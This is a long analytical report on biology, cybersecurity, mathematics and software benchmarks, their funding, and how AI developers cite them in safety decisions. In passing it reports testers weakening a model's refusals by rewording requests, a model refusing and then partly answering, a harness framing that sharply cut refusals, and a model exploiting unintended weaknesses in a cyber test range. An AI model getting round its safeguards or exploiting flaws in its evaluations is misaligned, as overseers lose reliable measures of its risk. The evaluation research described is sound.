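It is harder to tell when developers stopped using a benchmark, because a search found no announcement from any of the five leading developers that it had dropped one of the three. In November 2026, a newer company, Reflection AI, used four biology knowledge tests, all from SecureBio, and neither LAB-Bench nor WMDP was among them (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

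### Rising scores on the virology test

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. When SecureBio announced its results more than a year later, o3 had the highest score, 43.8%, and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. The best score rose steadily, by about eight points from o3 to GPT-5.5, but remained far below 100%.

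| Model | Version of the test | Score | Expert average | Share of experts beaten | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 322 questions | 33.6% | 22.1% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 322 questions | 37.6% | 22.1% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 322 questions | 43.8% | 22.1% | 94% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 322 questions | 52.0% | 22.1% | 100% | SecureBio |
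| Beam | 107 text questions from the 2026 revision | 52% | 21.1% | Not given | Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 | 107 text questions from the 2026 revision | 56.4% | 21.1% | Not given | Reflection AI |

The tied scores for Reflection's Beam and GPT-5.5 come from different tests. SecureBio released a revised version of the benchmark with 279 questions in July 2026, and Reflection used only the 107 that need no image. The table therefore does not show that open-weight models such as Beam and GLM-5.2 have caught up with GPT-5.5.

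Refusals can distort the scores too. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions, and OpenAI had switched off its biology filter for the test. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, however, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes a model with strong safeguards appear to know little, while leaving them out limits the score to the questions the model answered, which may not be typical. Testers who can get a version without filters before release avoid much of this problem.

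### What a high score says about risk

By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated. They considered the virology test much more informative because it focuses on practical knowledge that is hard to look up. WMDP's questions often reminded them of a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error inserted into a published procedure, but a real attacker could read the correct version.

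Ho and Berg's wider argument also applies to the virology test. Like Li and colleagues, they trusted low scores more than high ones, because question sets leave out much of what makes the real work difficult. Some laboratory skills come only from physical practice, and an attacker would also need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

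The reply is that we should still raise our estimate of the risk when models beat experts on hard, practical questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that misuse has been unlikely partly because so few people have access to the relevant skills, and that public AI models could give more people that access. Ho and Berg accepted much of this. They reasoned that not all practical know-how is physical, so anyone who thought a lack of know-how was the main obstacle should worry more after seeing the scores. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since the tests could not rule out that the model could seriously help an attacker.

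A small trial by Reflection AI allows a rough comparison between a model's test scores and how much it helps beginners. Beam had beaten the human reference scores on all four SecureBio knowledge tests, by 15 to 31 points. Reflection then gave 20 people with no science education five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical virology project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

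This only weakly supports the sceptics' view of beginners. Reflection had no comparison group working without AI, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. One Kimi user scored 56 against a group average of 6.6, so a few people may get far more from a model than most. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who would be better able to use expert advice. Larger trials with people are still needed, and a high virology score is a good reason to run them.

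### How SecureBio turned its test into a service

SecureBio built a service around its test, whereas many grant-funded benchmarks end with a paper and a public set of questions. In 2025 it licensed its tests to several leading developers, according to Mueller and Donoughe. It also measured expert baselines for developers, checked the quality of their tests and assessed models before release. Mueller and Donoughe hoped that licensing would get the tests used in real decisions instead of remaining "purely academic artifacts".

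SecureBio still depends on grants. In the same year it received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving and several from the Frontier Model Forum. It also took on some government work.

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 for its assessment of the model. It ran four question sets on one version, along with tests in which the model used biology software as an agent. Three scientists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions.

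The conversations and agent tests showed how the model handled risky requests, which the question sets could not. It usually recognised them and steered towards safer topics, but testers could sometimes weaken its refusals by rewording a request. In other cases it refused and then gave part of the answer. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a serious concern.

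Three of the question sets in the assessment were private successors to the virology test:

- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about routine laboratory methods. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%.
- World Class Biology has 96 questions that need written answers and very rare knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%.

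The questions in these three benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot check their quality. Models already score far above most experts on all three, so SecureBio will probably need to replace them too. Mueller and Donoughe do not link any of the three to a particular grant, so none counts as a funded benchmark.

The service also creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio earns money from companies whose models it assesses, and its grants from the Frontier Model Forum come partly from the same companies. A developer that disliked an assessment could decline to buy another. However, SecureBio published its criticisms of GPT-5.5's refusals, and the licences give it a reason to keep the tests up to date.

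It also publishes scores for models from nine companies on a public dashboard, using the same settings for each model, according to SecureBio's announcement. This partly solves a problem raised by Ho and Berg, who could rarely tell how one company's model would do on a test another company used, except on the saturated public benchmarks.

### LABBench2 and LifeSciBench

In 2026, FutureHouse and the company Edison Scientific released LABBench2, a successor to LAB-Bench with 1,912 tasks. Models must write their answers instead of choosing from a list, and many tasks require more steps than before. For example, models answered questions about a figure they were given in LAB-Bench, but in LABBench2 they may have to find the right paper first. In the cloning tasks, models must design a whole procedure, which software then checks. There are only 14 cloning tasks, so a score on them alone would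 be imprecise.

Laurent and colleagues found that models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench. Developers can therefore use LABBench2 to keep measuring the same skills after models saturate LAB-Bench. The team released the tasks and a harness, so other groups can run the benchmark without a licence.

The LABBench2 paper's acknowledgements list the contractors who wrote the tasks but no funder. A search found no use of the benchmark in any leading developer's model report. LABBench2 came out only in spring 2026, so developers have had little time to adopt it. Like LAB-Bench, it measures how useful a model is to researchers, so safety teams may prefer SecureBio's tests.

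OpenAI has built its own biology benchmark with a partner, Tacit Labs. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that neither version of LAB-Bench thoroughly tests expert judgement, such as weighing imperfect evidence and recommending a next step. Their benchmark has 750 tasks from 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. About half the tasks come with files such as images, data or sequences. Another 453 experts reviewed the tasks and agreed in over 96% of their ratings that the tasks were realistic and useful.

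Each task is marked against about 25 criteria. A model gets partial credit for each criterion it meets and passes the task if it earns at least 70% of the marks. The best of the five models tested, OpenAI's own life sciences model GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks. There were 171 tasks that no model passed.

Models therefore still have plenty of room to improve on LifeSciBench. OpenAI designed the benchmark and made three of the five models tested, and Google and xAI made the other two. Only a LifeSciBench score in another developer's model report would count as adoption.

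## Cybersecurity benchmarks in developers' model reports

At least three grant-funded benchmarks test whether a model can attack computer systems: Cybench, CVE-Bench and BountyBench. Anthropic reported Cybench scores until its models solved almost all of the benchmark's tasks, and OpenAI used CVE-Bench in a decision about a capability threshold. We found no use of BountyBench in either company's reports.

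### What a Cybench score measures

Capture-the-flag competitions are a well-established way to teach and test security skills. Cybench's tasks come from professional-level competitions and cover six subjects, including cryptography, web security and digital forensics. Each task is self-contained and typically tests one skill. When Zhang and colleagues released Cybench, the UK institute and OpenAI already had similar tests, but nobody else could run them. Cybench was public and included a working solution to every task, so users could rule out a broken task when a model failed.

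The human times give a rough scale of difficulty. In 2024, models solved 73% of the tasks that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes, and none that had taken longer. These times come from the fastest of many practised teams, so an ordinary security professional might need much longer. Times from different competitions are also hard to compare.

Partial credit for subtasks can change which model ranks first. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of whole tasks, compared with 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it had the highest subtask score, 46.8% to Claude's 43.9%.

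### One attempt or many

The number of attempts a model gets can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 5 of Cybench's 40 tasks (12.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 (17.5%). When Zhang and colleagues gave each model three attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, GPT-4o rose to 7 tasks and tied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still solved 7.

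The effect grows with more attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three attempts and 96% for thirty. Researchers call the average success rate of single attempts "pass@1" and the chance of at least one success in thirty attempts "pass@30", so this model's pass@1 on the task is 10% and its pass@30 is 96%.

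Pass@30 and pass@1 are both legitimate measures. Pass@30 is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and pass@1 when a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Developers use both, sometimes in the same model report, so a score means little without the number of attempts.

### How Cybench became too easy

The earliest model report found to use Cybench is Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic among Cybench's users, along with the British and American government testers. Several people who worked on *BountyBench* had also built Cybench, so they had an interest in showing that others used it, but Anthropic's later reports confirm that the company did.

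Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, covers 37 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic left out the other three because of technical problems and lack of time. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93% of single attempts and, with 30 attempts per task, solved all 37. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated about eighteen months after its release.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of 35 tasks, and the model succeeded every time. After finding that its software had marked some correct answers as wrong in earlier tests, the company published corrected scores for three older models.

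| Model | Pass@1 in the Opus 4.6 report (37 tasks) | Pass@1 in the Mythos Preview report (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 100% |

Opus 4.5's score rose ten points without any change to the model. Leaving out more tasks and correcting the grading may each have contributed to the gain.

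Accounts differ on whether Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview was the first to solve all of Cybench. Of the two, Opus 4.6 was first if solving each task once is enough. Mythos Preview has the stronger claim to a perfect record, because the corrected 100% for Opus 4.6 is rounded and could include up to five failures in 1,050 attempts. Neither model solved the whole benchmark in these tests, because Anthropic gave neither model all 40 tasks. If Opus 4.6 had failed every attempt at the three tasks left out, its original score would have been 86% instead of 93%.

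In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models, and was considering whether to stop reporting capture-the-flag results altogether. Anthropic later named four tests in its summary of the cyber results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Cybench was not among them.

Anthropic reported a Cybench score for Opus 4.6, which is the second level of adoption. The company had no formal cyber threshold when it tested the model, so the score could not show that the model had crossed one. Anthropic added safeguards against misuse, but it based its view of the model's abilities on a wider set of evidence, including its own attempts to use the model for hacking.

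### CVE-Bench and OpenAI's threshold decision

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses real software flaws instead of competition puzzles. It is named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws. The benchmark contains 40 critical flaws in free web applications, each rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity and all published within about six weeks in 2024. The team rebuilt each vulnerable application on an isolated system and worked out a successful attack, which took 5 to 24 hours per flaw.

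The benchmark has two settings. In the "one-day" setting, the model receives the published description of the flaw, as an attacker would have soon after disclosure. In the "zero-day" setting, it has to find a flaw by itself. In both settings, it succeeds if it carries out any of eight attacks, such as taking the site offline or logging in as the administrator.

This rule allows a model to succeed without finding the intended flaw. One agent did better in the zero-day setting than in the one-day setting, because without a description of the flaw it sometimes found an easier way to break in. CVE-Bench therefore measures whether a model can break into an application at all, which is what matters to the application's owner, but not whether it can exploit a particular flaw.

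Zhu and colleagues tested three agent designs, all using GPT-4o. With five attempts, the best result was 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists lower scores for the original benchmark, 10% and 12.5%. The starting point was low, though the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

The earliest use found in a model report is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), published eight months after the benchmark. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks in the zero-day setting without showing the model the applications' source code. Its experts considered the flaws in these tasks relatively straightforward, so it used the benchmark to measure how consistently a model succeeds. Frequent mistakes would make a large hacking campaign slower and easier to detect. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat OpenAI's earlier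 models but still made too many mistakes to meet the company's standard.

Three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It was the first model to pass the company's marks on all three of its main cyber tests, which also included a collection of professional-level competition tasks and a set of simulated network attacks. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, so it applied the stronger safeguards. CVE-Bench is therefore at the third level of adoption, which is citation in a threshold decision.

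The score was weaker evidence than this suggests. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored 87% and had not met the standard for consistency. OpenAI ran each of the 34 tasks three times, so a gap of three percentage points is about three runs out of 102. The two models differed much more on the simulated network attacks, with pass rates of 53% and 80%.

OpenAI also used version 1.0 of the benchmark. *CyberEvolver* explains that an audit found validity problems in how the benchmark originally judged success. Version 2.0 included fixes for them, and version 2.1 changed one of the eight goals. The problems could have made OpenAI's score too high or too low, and a score on a newer version would not be directly comparable.

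The grant records don't establish who paid for CVE-Bench, but in the paper's acknowledgements Zhu and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences for part of the funding. The timing rules out the foundation's April 2025 award to Daniel Kang as a source. The team also thanks the US AI Safety Institute for helping to develop the benchmark. If the institute's successor ran CVE-Bench, that would therefore be weaker evidence of adoption than its use of Cybench.

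### BountyBench

BountyBench, released in May 2025, covers defence as well as attack. Many companies pay outsiders a "bug bounty" for reporting flaws in their software. Zhang and colleagues took 40 of these flaws, with bounties from $10 to $30,485, from 25 real systems. They made three tasks from each flaw: find it, exploit it after reading a description, and repair it.

In one example, a user can delete another organisation's project because the software never checks who made the request. A model looking for the flaw must write an attack that works on the faulty software but fails on a repaired copy. The harness runs the attack on both to confirm that the model has found that particular flaw. For the repair task, the harness checks that a known attack no longer succeeds and that the rest of the software still works.

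The best agents repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 67.5%, but they found only 12.5% without help. Testers can also give models partial information, such as the general type of flaw, and can withhold more of it as models improve to keep the test difficult.

The BountyBench results also show that the harness can affect refusals. OpenAI's o3 model refused 14.1% of the time in the company's own coding tool but only 0.37% of the time in the Stanford team's harness, whose instructions explained that the work was legitimate security testing.

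The BountyBench paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy but does not specify the grant. It appeared ten months after the foundation awarded Stanford a grant for a cybersecurity benchmark, so that grant may have paid for BountyBench as well as Cybench.

No use of BountyBench was found in the cyber sections of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, or of OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. These reports come from only two companies, so the benchmark may be used elsewhere.

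### Are competition puzzles a good proxy for real attacks?

Zhu and colleagues objected that Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks do not reflect real-world conditions and leave out serious kinds of attack, such as altering a database. OpenAI also criticized its own competition tasks, writing in both reports that they test isolated skills along a path laid out in advance. A real campaign might involve deceiving employees, avoiding detection and changing plans when something fails.

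Results on CVE-Bench are good evidence for this criticism. The agent the Stanford team designed for Cybench solved only 2.5% of CVE-Bench in the one-day setting, even with five attempts. It worked well when it had a clear target but explored too little when it had to find one. The other two agents did better with the same model, so the difference came from the agent's design.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex provide more direct evidence. The model did no better than its predecessor on competition tasks but far better at the simulated network attacks. It failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks made by the security company Irregular. A tester who looked only at the competition tasks would have missed both the improvement and the remaining weakness.

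The Stanford team replied in the Cybench paper that carefully chosen puzzles can still be effective proxies. Some Cybench tasks involve real published flaws, and human competitors' solve times provide a measure of difficulty.

Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.6 report that it used Cybench because it was a common benchmark for comparing its models with other companies' and covered a broad range of skills. However, OpenAI used its own collection of competition tasks in the two reports above, so readers could not compare the two companies' models on Cybench. Anthropic also had private challenges, built with outside experts, that were meant to be harder and more realistic.

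A better argument for these puzzles is that a low score is stronger evidence than a high one, as with the biology question sets. A model that cannot exploit a flaw in a small, tidy program is unlikely to exploit one in a larger program that its owners keep updating. Anthropic used this reasoning for its exploitation challenges. OpenAI similarly treated success on its three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating. The argument is persuasive for 2024, when models failed most of Cybench, but it offers no reassurance about a model that solves every task.

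### What replaced them, and who paid

By late 2026, developers had moved towards tests based on real software. One of the most widely reported is CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks. In each task, the model reads a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to reproduce the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%, with one attempt per task.

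OpenAI also uses CyberGym, so the benchmark now provides some of the comparison between companies that Cybench was meant to offer. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (a version for security professionals), 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. These scores are close together and fairly near 100%, so CyberGym may not stay useful for long.

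ExploitGym, a harder benchmark, tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's own code. GPT-5.5 scored about 26% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%, according to Neowin. OpenAI later said GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both GPT-5.5-Cyber and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Anthropic also reports results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, a test based on Google's bug-finding service OSS-Fuzz, and a test of its own that uses the Firefox browser.

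The Firefox test was realistic, but it measured a narrower range of skills than its design suggests. Anthropic gave models 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine and ran five trials on each group. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, whichever group it started from, so the 250 trials mostly measured whether the model could exploit those two bugs. Anthropic ran the test again without them, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

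Other replacements are private, including OpenAI's Cyber Range, the source of the simulated network attacks. It had 15 scenarios when OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and the model completed 12 of them at least once in 16 attempts. In two scenarios, the model found unintended weaknesses in the test system, which OpenAI had to fix. Outsiders cannot check the private scenarios for such errors.

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models against current, commonly used systems, which makes it much closer to a real attack than Cybench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that success rates were still low, but that the model discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Such a test is also harder to share, because a successful answer may be a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

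Developers built some of the replacements themselves. OpenAI developed the Cyber Range, and Anthropic built the Firefox test after working with Mozilla, the browser's maker. It is unclear who paid for CyberGym, ExploitGym, ExploitBench or FrontierCyber, so this report does not count any of them as grant-funded.

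## Mathematics, software and AI-research benchmarks in model reports

Developers mostly report biology and cybersecurity benchmark scores in the safety chapters of model reports, where they judge how dangerous a model is. They mostly report scores in mathematics, programming and office work in launch announcements and in the chapters that show customers how much better the new model is.

A benchmark can become famous and appear in every major launch without bearing on a safety decision. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 covers weapons, AI research and cyberattacks in its second and third chapters. The results on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, are in the eighth chapter, "Capabilities".

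### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written its problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems range from number theory to algebraic geometry. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

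Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. The model can write and run Python code while it works, then submits a short function that returns its answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model could in principle get a point through a lucky shortcut. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises this objection to mathematics benchmarks in general, although FrontierMath's builders tried to choose answers that are hard to guess.

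The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Under the contract, Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement but received only in time for the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on December 20.

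At that launch, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2% (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*). In a new version of the FrontierMath paper that day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

#### The dispute over access

An Epoch contractor made the arrangement a public issue in January 2025 with a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided shared online editors to keep the problems from leaking. Many did not know that an AI company was paying for the work or that it would get the solutions.

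Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was involved. It later conceded in a statement that the contract had never prevented it from telling every contributor that a company was involved.

Critics also doubted o3's score of 25%, which would mean little if OpenAI had trained the model on the problems. Besiroglu said a verbal agreement prohibited this, and several commenters urged him to get it in writing. OpenAI denied using the data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3.

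Access to the problems can help a developer even if it never trains on them. A company that can run the test whenever it likes can compare many small experimental models, keep the designs that do best and build on them, whereas a single score for a finished model only shows how good that model is. Some commenters thought this would speed up the progress that contributors had hoped to warn about. Others replied that developers already have plenty of hard problems, and that the public benefits from knowing how capable models are.

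Epoch had not finished the 50-problem held-out set that could have settled part of the argument. Besiroglu's first reply implied that the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that it was still in development, and the later statement confirmed this. OpenAI would receive the problems but not their solutions. Glazer personally believed the o3 score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch ran its own test.

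Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and scored it at about 10%. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) took the gap between this and OpenAI's higher December score as a reason to examine benchmark claims more closely. The gap is weak evidence of cheating, though, because OpenAI's December test used more computing power, a different selection of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290) and possibly a better harness. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI had also published a lower score from a more modest setup that roughly matched Epoch's result.

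#### Wrong answers and later scores

An audit found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, a bigger flaw than any mentioned in the dispute. Epoch then released a second version in June 2026, which corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The 350 included Tier 4, a later set of 50 research-level problems, some of which Epoch had thought AI might be unable to solve for decades.

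Scores on the first version therefore made models look weaker than they were. When Epoch AI uses them in its index of model capabilities, it assumes that no model could score on the faulty problems and scales the results up. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), on a system of AI agents for research mathematics, reports 23 correct answers out of 48 on the first version of Tier 4, or 48%. Epoch estimates that 40% of the problems in that tier were faulty, so the adjusted score would be about 80%.

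| System | Date | Tested by | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, before release | December 2024 | OpenAI | First version | Just over 25% |
| o3, as released | April 2025 | Epoch AI | First version | About 10% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | Epoch AI | First version | 24.8% |
| AI co-mathematician | May 2026 | Epoch AI | First version, Tier 4 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | Epoch AI | Second version, Tier 4 | About 75% |
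| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Epoch AI | Second version, Tier 4 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Epoch AI | Second version, Tiers 1–3 | 87% |

The scores for Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) are also the best evidence that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath gave it no lasting lead. Anthropic could not see the private problems, but The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4. These scores do not show whether access helped o3 eighteen months earlier.

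Epoch regularly tests models from all the major developers, but its own tests do not count as adoption. OpenAI's announcement reaches the second level, but OpenAI had bought the benchmark. *AI co-mathematician* is a better example of independent use. Its developers had Epoch enter the problems and collect the answers, so they never saw the test.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 lists sections for other mathematics tests, such as RiemannBench and ArxivMath, but not for FrontierMath. A search found no developer that cited FrontierMath in a decision about a capability threshold. Other companies depend on Epoch to run the private problems, which makes the benchmark less convenient for their own reports.

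Epoch has since changed its terms. It sells access to the programs that check solutions to a set of unsolved problems released in January 2026, and promises every buyer the same terms (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*). In September it added 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget (Epoch AI's *AI in math*). Because the problems are unsolved, there is also no answer key for a sponsor to see in advance.

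According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, Open Philanthropy's small grant for FrontierMath paid for a tournament in which mathematicians would attempt some of the problems, to provide a human baseline. It also paid for tests of whether the benchmark captured everything models could do.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. They wanted a broad academic test to replace older ones such as MMLU, on which leading models were scoring above 90%. Almost 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

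Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers advertised the prizes in advance to get people to write questions, so the exam counts as a funded benchmark. SafeBench's prizes, by contrast, went to finished benchmarks. A search found no foundation grant for the exam.

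Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve them, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection. About three quarters of the questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice.

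Early scores were low (2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1), partly because the organisers had already discarded most questions that such models could answer. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how far models were from expert knowledge in general. Later scores are more informative because the organisers did not use the newer models to filter the questions.

Phan and colleagues thought that models might score above 50% by the end of 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions.

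The organisers published the questions and kept a separate private set to detect models that had learned the public ones. Publication made the exam easy for any developer to run, but models that can search the web might find the answers online. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 lists the exam under tests of search, and an appendix gives the blocklist Anthropic used, presumably to keep the model away from sites with the answers.

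The exam is unlikely to be used in a threshold decision, because it does not test the most dangerous knowledge or the ability to act on it. The organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction and warned that a high score would not show that a model could do research by itself.

### GPQA

Western developers highlighted GPQA more than any other science question set in 2025. It has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and developers usually report results on its hardest part, GPQA Diamond.

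A search found no grant record that names GPQA. It came out in November 2023, the same month Open Philanthropy opened its call, so a grant from that call cannot have paid for it. Its builders may have had earlier support, but this report does not count it as a funded benchmark without a statement from them or a funder.

GPQA is probably popular because it is convenient. Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond as one of the first two benchmarks it ran itself because it was easy to run, not yet saturated and already in common use. Common use encourages further use, since each new user makes the scores more useful for comparison.

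Even on a simple question set such as GPQA, scores can depend on who runs the test. Anthropic reported 65% for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, but Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%. Epoch attributed the gap to test settings. Some weak models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they did not write their answers in the required format. Large gaps appear to be unusual, as Epoch later found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its results.

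By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room to distinguish newer models. Anthropic's list of tests for Claude Opus 5, a month later, has no section for GPQA Diamond.

### SWE-bench and the Princeton grant

SWE-bench tests models on real problems that users reported in open-source software. The model must change the code so that the software's tests pass. SWE-bench did not result from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, but it is easy to think it did, because one of its authors, Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton, also leads the project that received a grant for a benchmark of LLM agents in software engineering.

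The grant could not have funded the original SWE-bench, which appeared in October 2023, a month before the call opened. Good Ventures dates the award to May 2024. The widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, came out after the award, in August 2024, but it was a joint effort by OpenAI and the SWE-bench team. OpenAI had developers check its 500 tasks for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

A search found no named product of the grant, so it is unclear what the grant produced. One candidate is SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds images to the programming tasks and came from the same group five months after the award. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 has a section for it, along with three other versions of SWE-bench. If the builders or the funder confirmed that the grant produced SWE-bench Multimodal, this would be a clear case of a developer reporting a score on the grant's product.

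SWE-bench Verified was part of safety testing for a time. Anthropic's 2025 report on the Claude 4 models used its hardest tasks as one check of whether a model could do long engineering work without help. In the contents of the Opus 5 report, the benchmark appears only under general capabilities.

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Seeing problems in training raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so nobody can tell from the total how good the model is.

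Anthropic continued to report it, and in June 2026 gave scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. These scores may partly reflect recall, since a model that has seen the accepted solution can pass a test that would reject a different correct solution. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the same models scored 80.3% and 80.0%.

### Tests of AI research and office work

AI-research benchmarks are more relevant to the risks that safety frameworks cover, because a model that can do AI researchers' work could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

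RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, has seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster without changing its result. For a human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and their lead grew with more time.

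Google DeepMind used five of RE-Bench's seven tasks in its 2025 safety tests of Gemini 2.5, leaving out the other two because they needed internet access. RE-Bench therefore appeared in a safety chapter, where benchmarks outside biology and cybersecurity are rarer than in launch announcements. A search found no grant tied to RE-Bench by name.

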